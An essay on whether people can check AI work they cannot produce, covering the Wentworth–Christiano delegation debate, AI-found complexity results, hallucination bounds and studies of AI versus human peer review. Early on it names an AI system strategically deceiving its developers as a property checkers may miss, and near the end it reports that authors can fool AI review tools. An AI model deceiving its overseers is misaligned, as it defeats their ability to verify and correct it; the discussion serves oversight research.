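Such cases are central to a wider dispute. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that people could delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. In one thought experiment, a person splits a question among AI assistants, which split their parts among further assistants until each part is small enough to answer immediately. Wentworth traces his disagreement with Christiano to a single assumption, that verifying solutions is generally easy. If verification is easy, delegation works almost everywhere. Wentworth thinks delegation mostly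 fails, because people do not know what to look for.

Wentworth's evidence comes from the objects in his own house. He believes that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had not noticed. For instance, someone may sit for months at a desk that holds her neck at a bad angle. Because she adjusts without thinking and the pain comes hours later, it takes some investigation to connect the pain to the desk. Buyers who cannot see such a defect do not pay to avoid it, so manufacturers have little reason to remove it. Wentworth expects AI systems to produce safety research with defects that are similarly hard to notice.

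He also argues that choosing a refrigerator is not an NP problem. That would require a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and he has no idea how to write one. Even a supposed proof that a certain model was best would not help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had misstated Christiano's view. They said Christiano claims that verification is typically easier than generation, not that it is easy. One mentioned that Christiano thinks it is hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good. The household objects are weak evidence against this comparative claim, because a buyer may miss what is wrong with a chair but can still judge its comfort far more easily than she could build a better one.

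Wentworth replied that a single property can block the whole plan if nobody can verify it and people would not survive using an AI system that lacked it. One of his examples is whether the system is strategically deceiving its developers. His argument therefore did not need most properties to be hard to verify. A defender of the comparative view answered that people can detect some forms of deception, and that what they detect is evidence about how often a training method produces the others.

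The comparative claim, that checking is easier than producing, is the more credible of the two, but it is not enough to keep people in charge of checking. Reviewing a system for deception could be ten times easier than building it and still be beyond any human reviewer. The editor needs to be able to catch the errors that would do serious harm, however hard the story was to write.

### What fell in October 2026

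Even within NP, the size of the gap between checking and finding is less certain than it once seemed. The standard example is 3-SAT, which starts with a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

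If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure solves 3-SAT. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced a stronger conjecture in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that for some constant *c* above zero, every procedure that solves 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. If so, adding a certain fixed number of variables would always double the work of finding a solution while barely lengthening the check.

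On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. The model's procedure takes a number of steps in which the exponent is, apart from a constant factor,

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any *c* the procedure eventually takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies supplied versions that a formal proof checker had accepted.

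*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains that researchers had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version that is therefore also false, to argue that many other problems are hard. One is finding a clique, a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. These arguments now have a false premise, but their conclusions may still be true. The new procedure gives no improvement on some well-known NP problems, including the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

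The refutation changes nothing for problems of practical size. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant factor ignored, the fraction in the exponent is still 1 at 65,536 variables and falls to one half only when the number of variables has 78 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the OpenAI paper's own settings to calculate when its procedure starts to do better than trying every possibility. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), and no computer could store a larger input.

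An argument that people can check what they cannot find does not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis, only a large gap between the difficulty of checking and finding for problems of the size that people meet. For 3-SAT, that gap is as large as before. Anyone who wants a general statement can use the weaker assumption suggested in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which is that, for some *c* between 0 and 1, no procedure solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power *n*ᶜ steps. Finding a solution would still be beyond any fast procedure.

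More importantly, people's long failure to find a better procedure is now weaker evidence that none exists. Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing several such assumptions two years earlier, and published the list after three had failed within about a month. For each of the three, his main reason was that many people had looked for a better procedure without success. The other two failures concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, both of which were already in P. Anthropic's improvements on these two problems were tiny, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

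Gasarch has a better reason for believing P ≠ NP. Every problem in NP can be translated into the general version of 3-SAT, so a fast procedure for 3-SAT would provide a fast procedure for all of them. None of the three failed assumptions had comparable support. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and then OpenAI, released on the same day in November, of an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The proofs encourage those who expect a gap, but they do not settle P versus NP itself.

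The refutation also illustrates a version of "ask for a plainer one". Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that gave up the best bound for simplicity, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof. In this case, people made the machine's work easier to check after it appeared, without needing its producer to cooperate.

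### How errors of judgement become false statements

Complexity theory compares the best possible procedures, so it does not settle whether a particular machine is better at checking than at producing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a relation between the two abilities in a base model, which is a language model that has been through only the first stage of training, where it learns to predict text.

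Their proof turns the model into a judge. Imagine a test made up half of valid answers, drawn from the training text, and half of false answers, picked at random from all the plausible false ones. The model counts as accepting an answer if it gives that answer a high enough probability. In the simple case where every question has *v* valid and *e* false answers, the threshold is 1/*e*. Kalai and colleagues show that

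err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − *v*/*e* − δ.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" is also a valid answer. The judging error and the value of δ below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | Share of the test answers that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?") | 20% |
| *v*/*e* | Valid answers per question divided by false ones | 2/364, or about 0.5% |
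| δ | Difference between the share of the model's own answers that it accepts and the share of the training answers that it accepts | 1% |
| err | Share of the model's own answers that are false | at least 40% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 38% |

A model that misjudges one test answer in five must therefore give a false birthday at least 38% of the time.

This is because each kind of misjudgement makes the model produce falsehoods. Suppose it accepts a share *a* of the false answers. Each of these has a probability above 1/*e*, so the model produces them at least a share *a* of the time. Suppose it also rejects a share *r* of the valid answers in the training text. It must then reject the same share of its own answers, to within δ. At most a share *v*/*e* of its answers can be both rejected and valid, because there are only *v* valid answers to a question and each rejected one has a probability of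 at most 1/*e*. The other rejected answers are false. In total, the model therefore produces falsehoods at least *a* + *r* − *v*/*e* − δ of the time. Since the test is half valid and half false, *a* + *r* is twice the error rate in judging.

The term δ is a limited measure of calibration, and the standard objective in the first stage of training keeps it small. Without δ, the bound would be wrong. Suppose 10% of the training answers to questions about birthdays are "I don't know", and a model gives that reply every time. The model never produces a falsehood, yet it misjudges 45% of the test because it rejects all the true dates. It accepts 100% of its own answers but only 10% of the training answers, so δ is 90% and the bound falls below zero.

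Kalai and colleagues conclude that false answers are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, though it then no longer matches the training text. They argue that confident falsehoods persist partly because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scored better by guessing. This suggests that the problem results from training and scoring, which developers can change. Their proof that base models give false answers does not depend on the model producing one word at a time, the feature that Quattrociocchi and colleagues emphasised.

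The inequality implies that a model with poor judgement will produce false output. It does not rule out a model that judges well and still produces false output, because the bound is uninformative when err_iiv is near zero.

### Models that can check what they cannot produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that such a model is possible. They studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train or select better ones. One way of getting a score is to compare the probability that a model gives an answer after training, π, with the probability that it gave before, π₀:

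score = β · ln(π/π₀), where β is a positive constant.

This score depends on how much the probability has changed, not on how high it is. Training could therefore make every correct answer outscore every incorrect one by raising the probability of each correct answer by a modest factor relative to the incorrect ones. Razin and colleagues show that a model can separate the two by a margin *m* while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(*m*/β). If *m* equals β, that limit is about 2.7. A model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer would end with a chance of less than three in a billion, yet it would rank every pair of answers correctly.

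One experiment compared checking with producing on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP. The researchers trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes in which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, it ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of pairs. When asked to produce a cycle, it failed every time, even on the networks it had trained on.

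The task was narrow, and choosing the better of two answers is easier than judging one on its own. Razin and colleagues' main finding was that this kind of checker's scores depend heavily on the particular words of an answer. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, the scores often became less reliable than those of a more direct design. So a model may learn to check without learning to produce, but what it has learned may depend partly on surface features.

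#### Facts that models recognise before they can recall them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked how well models produced answers and how well they judged them as the models learned. They point out that researchers use "generation–verification gap", the difference between these two abilities, for at least three different things. A factual gap is like recognising a name on a list without being able to recall it. A computational gap is found in puzzles such as Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is like recognising great prose without being able to write it. They describe the computational gap as provable for many problems, but this overstates what is known about NP, since nobody has proved that any NP problem lacks a fast solution.

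They concentrated on factual gaps because they could control what a model had read. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each. They then trained eight models on these sentences, two sizes from each of four families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The training included no questions. At each stage they asked the models to supply the answer, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

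In every model family, the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance but hardly ever gave the right one itself. The gap usually closed with more training, though one of the smallest models never closed it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

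When the researchers changed a fact in the training sentences, the models soon gave the new answer to an open question. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was wrong. Real news has the same gap, since a report that a company has appointed a new director seldom adds that earlier articles naming someone else are out of date. A model with this weakness would approve an outdated claim that it would not produce itself.

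#### The same pattern in larger models

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training data of commercial models, so they used facts that the web covers to different degrees. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about share index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. With little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the answers. With more coverage, they could verify answers that they could not reliably produce, and with the most, they did both well. The models reached this last stage first on recent and widely reported facts, and never fully reached it on the lottery numbers.

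To score the models as producers, the researchers used the average probability of giving the right answer. As verifiers, the models faced a user who proposes a wrong answer with probability α. The score is

U = (1 − α) · (share of right answers accepted) + α · (share of wrong answers rejected).

They then subtracted the larger of α and 1 − α, because a verifier could score that much by always giving the same verdict.

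For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If users are wrong half the time, U is 84%. Always giving the same verdict would yield a U of 50%, so the model gained 34 of a possible 50 points, or about two thirds. It is therefore better at checking scores than at producing them, but by less than a comparison of 84% with 50% suggests.

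The result depends heavily on α. If users are wrong only one time in ten, U is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 88%, or about 81%. Accepting everything would score 90%. By this measure, the model is worse for these users than no checker, even though it verifies better than it produces.

Davidson and colleagues also imagine two people, one of them right, who disagree about the score of such a game. If the model checks both proposed scores, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so the two people would at least know they needed another source.

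Asking a second model helps less than it might seem to. On share prices, both companies' models were right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as would be expected by chance. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing and verifying, and the gap was wider in smaller versions of the models. The smaller versions lost more of their ability to reject false statements, which a checker most needs, than of their ability to accept true ones.

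These experiments concern single facts in short sentences, so they do not show how well a model could check a long argument. In the controlled part, another language model graded the answers. Davidson and colleagues think the gap comes from the choice of training data and is probably not a fundamental limit of the models' design, since it closed when models had seen a fact often enough.

Earlier work had found the opposite. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), Peter West and colleagues described models that produced impressive work but did worse when asked to judge it or answer questions about it. The two findings are compatible. A model can write a good paragraph by keeping to subjects it handles well, just as a programmer can write a program that obviously halts, but a judge has to assess whatever it is given. Which ability a model acquires first therefore depends on the task and on who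 chooses the material.

### Why hard checks do not favour people

None of these limits on checking applies only to machines. Turing's proof rules out any mechanical procedure for deciding whether programs halt, including one that a person carries out with pencil and paper. Anyone who claims that people escape this limit would have to show that human judgement is not mechanical. Lucas tried to do this with Gödel's theorem and failed. Kalai and colleagues note that if P ≠ NP, the problems without fast solutions are hard for every ordinary computer. No one has shown that people can solve large instances of these problems quickly.

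People have no more of an advantage over machines at easy checks than at hard ones. If verifying a proof takes less skill than finding it, a machine, like a person, may be able to verify a proof it cannot find. Developers can also use an easy check to reward a model during training, so the tasks that people find easiest to check tend to be the first that machines learn.

A person has an advantage when she has evidence that the machine lacks. The owner of the badly placed desk can feel the pain in her neck, and no theorem about checking gives a machine access to that. But she felt it for months without connecting it to the desk. A machine that received a daily report of the pain and a photograph of her posture might have made the connection sooner.

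## Tests on research papers: planted errors and blind comparisons of reviews

Journal editors usually send a submitted paper to a few experts in the field, who look for mistakes and advise on whether to publish it. This process, peer review, is demanding because a reviewer needs much of the skill that went into the paper. It is also one of the few kinds of verification that researchers have tested on hundreds of people and later on machines, in one case with the same papers.

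### How to plant an error

Since no complete list of an ordinary paper's mistakes exists, testers often add mistakes of their own. They usually work in four steps:

1. They choose papers, preferably sound ones that the reviewers have not read.
2. They insert errors from a fixed list, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, and record each one in an answer key.
3. They collect reviews of the altered papers.
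4. They compare each review with the key and count the planted errors that it identifies.

Inserting errors that a reader could detect is harder than it looks. If a tester changes a number and nothing else in the paper conflicts with the new value, no reader could notice. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) complains that testers rarely establish that a reader could find their errors. The errors Alharbi inserts contradict something that remains in the paper. One changes the speed-up in the abstract to 2.5 times but leaves it at 2.25 in the results.

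Scoring needs a rule for what counts as finding an error, because a remark that the statistics need more care would fit almost any paper. Alharbi gives credit only when a review identifies both where the error is and what is wrong. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of papers with planted errors, tests whether a model can identify the passage that contains the error and rank suspected errors by how likely each is to be major.

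The resulting score measures recall, not precision. An alarm that matches none of the planted errors may be false, or it may be a genuine mistake in the original paper, and someone with the right expertise has to check which.

### What *BMJ* reviewers found

The best-known human baseline comes from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials about ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, put nine major and five minor errors into each report, and gave the journal's reviewers three weeks to assess each one. The reviewers were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study. Two researchers independently counted the major errors each review mentioned, and their counts agreed closely.

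*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives results for 607 reviewers, who found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on the failings of established journals, adds that the reviewers found only about one of the five minor errors per paper. Scores varied widely, and a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found about half of the major errors in the first paper.

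The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a method of assigning patients that favoured one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Most reviewers recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right verdict on papers this bad, so a referee can give an editor good advice while missing two thirds of the errors.

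Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit did not last. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received exercises to do at home, and a control group received nothing. On the second paper, the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, while the control group found 2.13. About six months after the training, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review that pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found that training had no effect on the quality of reports.

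These scores show what volunteers found in the time they chose to spend, a little under two hours per paper. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper. They also note that reviewers may have tried harder because they knew researchers were watching, and that a few discovered the original articles, realised that someone had altered them, and searched more closely. Only about half of the reviewers they approached took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

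The scores are therefore a suitable baseline for the referees an editor can actually get, but much too low for the best human methodologists.

Human reviewers outside medicine also miss planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of reviewing at a machine-learning conference, cites an earlier experiment at a major conference in the same field, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

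### Language models on the same trials

Machines were unimpressive at finding planted errors at first. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), researchers wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with one deliberate error, and gave them to GPT-4, the only model that had found the error in their pilot. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of the field.

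In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the *BMJ* material to 15 models. The team also made a second set by putting the same 14 types of error into reports of randomised trials published in 2026. Unlike the new set, the altered *BMJ* papers had been public for two decades, so a model might have been trained on them, or even on the list of errors.

The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, and people found about 27%, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 99% on the newer trials. Its score did not fall on new material, which suggests that its high score on the old papers did not come mainly from memory. Reviews took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

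The human figure of 27% is a little below the 29% to 33% for major errors and roughly matches the reviewers' averages across all 14 errors, major and minor.

Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* for the Russian science site N + 1, reports that two language models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both judges come from Anthropic, and so does the top scorer. A model may favour text from its own family even when it isn't told who wrote it, because the style can be familiar.

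This is a good reason to distrust the order of the top models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94%, and a slight preference for Anthropic's style could account for the few points between it and Opus 5.5. But such a preference is a poor explanation for the gap between the models and the human reviewers. The judges marked against a fixed key, which left them less freedom than a request for an overall opinion would have. None of the judges was an OpenAI model, and even the weakest model tested found about twice as many errors as the human reviewers.

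General leniency in the model judges would be a more serious problem than favouritism towards models from their own family. Human raters scored the *BMJ* reviewers many years ago. If the model judges give credit for vaguer remarks than those raters did, every model's score is inflated relative to the human reviewers'. Researchers could correct for this by having the same judges rescore a sample of the old human reviews, or by having people score a sample of the machine reviews. Leniency would have to be extreme to raise a score from 27% to 96%, but it could explain much of the weakest model's lead.

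Гоменюк, a medical journalist, advises treating the models like a spelling checker and not as a full alternative to referees, partly because a mistake in an article does not prove that the underlying study is fundamentally flawed. This is sensible advice about how to treat the errors a model flags, but it does not make up for the errors that human reviewers missed. Ordinary referees working under ordinary conditions no longer do better than the models at finding standard methodological errors in reports of clinical trials. Nobody has shown how a specialist with a week to spend would compare.

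### A codebook for errors in economics

The *BMJ* list has 14 errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a more systematic test for economics in *Verifying the Verifiers*. From January to April 2026, their project used AI to generate 1,000 studies of public policies around the world. Hiring skilled reviewers for all of them would have cost too much, so the checking had to be automatic, and they needed to know how far they could trust the checker.

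The benchmark is based on the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), which covers the errors an empirical study can contain. Suppose a paper reports that it used census data on the same units over several years, applied a certain kind of regression, and found that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Any of these statements could be false, so a good checker should test them all. The CRED codebook, now at version 0.92, lists the ways they can be wrong, and the benchmark measures how often a model detects errors of the listed types.

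The share of errors that models found rose very quickly. The first models trained to reason step by step, from about eighteen months before the paper, found around 30%. The best models of February 2026 found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90. The lowest cost of finding a fifth of them fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months.

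The 99% applies to papers with one error each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall gets worse when a paper contains several. Even if recall stayed the same, a checker would be less likely to find every error in a paper with several. If it finds each error with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all *k* errors with probability *r*ᵏ. With five errors, a checker with 99% recall would find them all 95% of the time, while one that misses one in six would find them all only about 40% of the time. The measured drop in recall would lower these chances further. Surprisingly, Opus 5.5 found nearly all of the 14 errors in each of the clinical papers, most likely because they were of familiar types that a model can check for one by one.

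The precision results come from a different model than the 99% recall. Measuring precision required an expert to judge which of the errors a model flagged were real, and the researchers did this with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The models' stated confidence was also too poorly calibrated to show which papers a person could safely leave unread. This limits how much human labour such a system can save, because an editor who cannot tell the safe verdicts from the doubtful ones has to review both.

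CRED compares models with one another, with the answer key and with their price, but it has no human baseline. A score of 99% leaves people little room to do better on single errors of the listed types, but it does not show how many of those errors an economist would have found. The steep rise in scores matters more for the future of the human lead than the final score does. The share of errors missed fell from 70% to 1% in eighteen months while developers kept building language models, as one would expect if the weakness were temporary rather than a limit in the design.

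### Tests in which models missed most of the errors

Other tests from the same months had very different results. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference and had two models review the papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors. When Alharbi instructed them to cross-check the numbers in the abstract against the results and the figures against the text, they found 22.2%.

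The models also gave generous marks. On a ten-point scale, human reviewers had given clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8, while the models gave every group between 7.0 and 8.1. Giving the models the papers' figures made them worse at detecting errors. The models did not reliably check a purely visual error against its figure in any review, and half of the reviews they wrote without access to any figures described them anyway.

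Alharbi concludes that current models are unsuitable as scorers or screeners. But the two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, date from around the turn of 2025, and their scores are below the 30% that CRED gives for the first reasoning models. The results are evidence of what an institution would get if it ran an old, openly available model on its own computers, as some might for confidentiality, but not of what the best models of late 2026 can do. Pixtral-Large also judged its own reviews, although Alharbi rechecked a sample of 63 judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

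Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it tested four models that were current in October 2026. Hamroun took 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and added one field-specific flaw to each. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

Several differences between the tests could explain the gap between 60.5% and 99%. The flaws in Hamroun's test varied with the field, while Rust's team and the CRED benchmark used fixed lists of recognised types. Hamroun also requested ordinary review reports, in which a model may use its space to discuss the literature or the writing, whereas CRED measures detection directly. Alharbi's result suggests that this second difference matters, because a short instruction to verify almost doubled the same model's recall. The choice of model clearly matters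 too, since the best of Hamroun's four found more than three times as many flaws as the worst.

*Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) supports this reading. Its system has a model work through a manuscript in detail before writing a review, and it detected a high share of the logical contradictions that researchers had inserted into conference papers. The improvement came from both the underlying model and the way it was used. So a low score may show that someone gave the model the wrong task. An editor who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and asks for a review should not expect it to catch as many errors as a system built to look for them.

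Hamroun also collected reviews of the unaltered articles. Of 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection, and Hamroun counts this against the models because the articles had already passed review at leading journals. This inference is weaker than it looks, since published articles can contain serious mistakes and referees at such journals often demand major revision of papers they later accept. The disagreement among the models is stronger evidence against them. One recommended revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so such a verdict depends more on the model than on the paper.

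### Blind comparisons of whole reviews

Authors want a review to cover whether the argument holds together, which objections readers will raise, and how to address them, as well as any mistakes. No answer key can cover all of that, so some researchers ask a judge to compare complete reviews without telling the judge who wrote them.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used an unusually strong human baseline, reviews from Harvard's rapidPeer service. The service pays outside experts well to read a colleague's draft in full and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The study included every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews.

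Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper in two ways. In one, it received the anonymised manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, and it had no tools. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI model and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge so that an Anthropic model would not be grading Claude's reviews.

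Model judges can be swayed by the order in which they read two texts, so in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 compared each pair of human and machine reviews twice, once in each order. A review won only if the judge preferred it both times. In the main comparison, the judge saw the two reviews but not the paper. This is a weakness, because a confident criticism of something the paper never said can look excellent to a judge that has not read it. In a later check, the judge also had the manuscript. The machine's review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and the human review never won in both orders.

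Using a judge from another company avoids bias towards a model's own family, but the judge may still be biased towards machine-written prose in general. King and Worthington cite research showing that models can favour text by other models, and other work showing that overall quality scores can be inflated for reviews that are fluent but generic. To address these problems, they rewrote the human reviews in the machine's style and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. The proportion of incorrect claims in the machine reviews was about a third of that in the human reviews, and the machine reviews contained no invented sources.

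They also asked three former editors of leading journals to judge ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing who had written them. The editors preferred the machine's review in a large majority of cases. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because it does not rely on a machine to judge the reviews, but it is also the smallest. With 30 judgements, a preference rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Editors too may recognise a machine's style.

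Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, considers King and Worthington's method flawed but thinks their paper raises a fundamental question about what science is for. King and Worthington acknowledge a large gap in their study, since they did not measure how much the papers improved once their authors had acted on the reviews. A long list of reasonable suggestions may win a side-by-side comparison and still be less useful than one objection that makes an author start again. The rapidPeer instructions also asked for comprehensive advice, which a machine can produce far more easily than a professor can.

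#### Criticism by criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews into separate criticisms rather than relying on overall impressions. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals for which the official referees' reports and the manuscript the referees saw were public. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to any code and supplementary files. 45 scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms.

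For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, she rated its importance on a three-level scale. If it mattered at all, she then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, of the highest importance and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human referee for each paper.

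| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive | Number fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92% | 48% | 544 |
| Worst human referee | 79% | 36% | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% | 236 |

The numbers in the last column count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it, which happened on 27 of the papers.

GPT-5.2 had a higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best referee on each paper, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that referee. But the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the referees had no limit. Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a stricter test for the models, but it could equally have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out its weaker ones. The best referee made about twice as many fully positive criticisms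 as any model. An author who can easily ignore trivial remarks would probably prefer that referee's report.

People still did better on correctness, the part of the rating closest to verification. The best human referee was wrong or unclear in about 8% of criticisms, and the models in 14% to 18%. Much of the models' trouble came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and exaggerating minor issues.

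This conflicts with King and Worthington's finding that the machine made fewer incorrect claims. The models could explain the difference, since Opus 4.8 is a later version of the Claude model that Kim and colleagues tested. The choice of people could also explain it, because the best of several *Nature* referees, chosen afterwards, is harder to beat than one expert assigned in advance. Or the difference could come from how the researchers decided which claims were correct. Even specialists are an imperfect standard. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed about its correctness 86% of the time, but they accepted most criticisms, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

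#### Two journals with opposite results

King and Worthington cite two comparisons on ordinary journal submissions, whose results also conflict. Human referees raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know the source of each review rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

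The studies may not contradict each other, because one looked at the detail and variety of the points and the other at editors' ratings of quality. A review can do well on one measure without doing well on the other. The *BMJ Open* result also agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings on variety. They found that two models reviewing the same paper made the same criticism of the same passage in about 21% of the pairs they compared, against about 3% for two human referees. Three models together criticised 83% of the passages or results that human referees had criticised, but made only 46% of the referees' criticisms.

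No human referee made about a quarter of the models' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. When one model replaced one referee, the variety of the panel hardly changed. These results suggest that a journal would gain more from adding one model to a panel of people than from replacing the panel with three models.

### Reviewing by machine at scale

AI conferences have the strongest reasons to try machine review. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI-26, received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The organisers added one clearly labelled machine review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. King and Worthington call this the largest deployment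 of machine review so far.

AAAI-26 kept its human reviewers, so it is evidence of how its organisers chose to divide the work, not of who reviews better. The computer scientist James Zou has given AI assistance to human reviewers in a randomised experiment covering roughly 20,000 reviews. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), he thinks models are good at spotting gaps but judgement calls still need people. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that King and Worthington have shown in a limited way that machines can help authors improve papers. But he wants an accountable editor, with human reviewers whom that editor trusts, to decide what to publish.

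Turner's argument is about who should hold the role, and it would apply even if the machines' recall were perfect. Verma is partly concerned about effects on science itself, because a machine's evaluations could shape what researchers write. If every journal used the same few models, the models' shared preferences would affect every paper and do far more damage than one eccentric referee.

Shared weaknesses also make manipulation easier. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes review tools that authors could mislead, and Clanuwat found that a system with high error detection was still vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Planted-error tests don't measure this vulnerability, because nobody has arranged the rest of the paper to hide the error from a particular reader. An author who knows which model will review her paper can privately test revisions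 on it until she gets a good review, which she can't do with an anonymous human referee.

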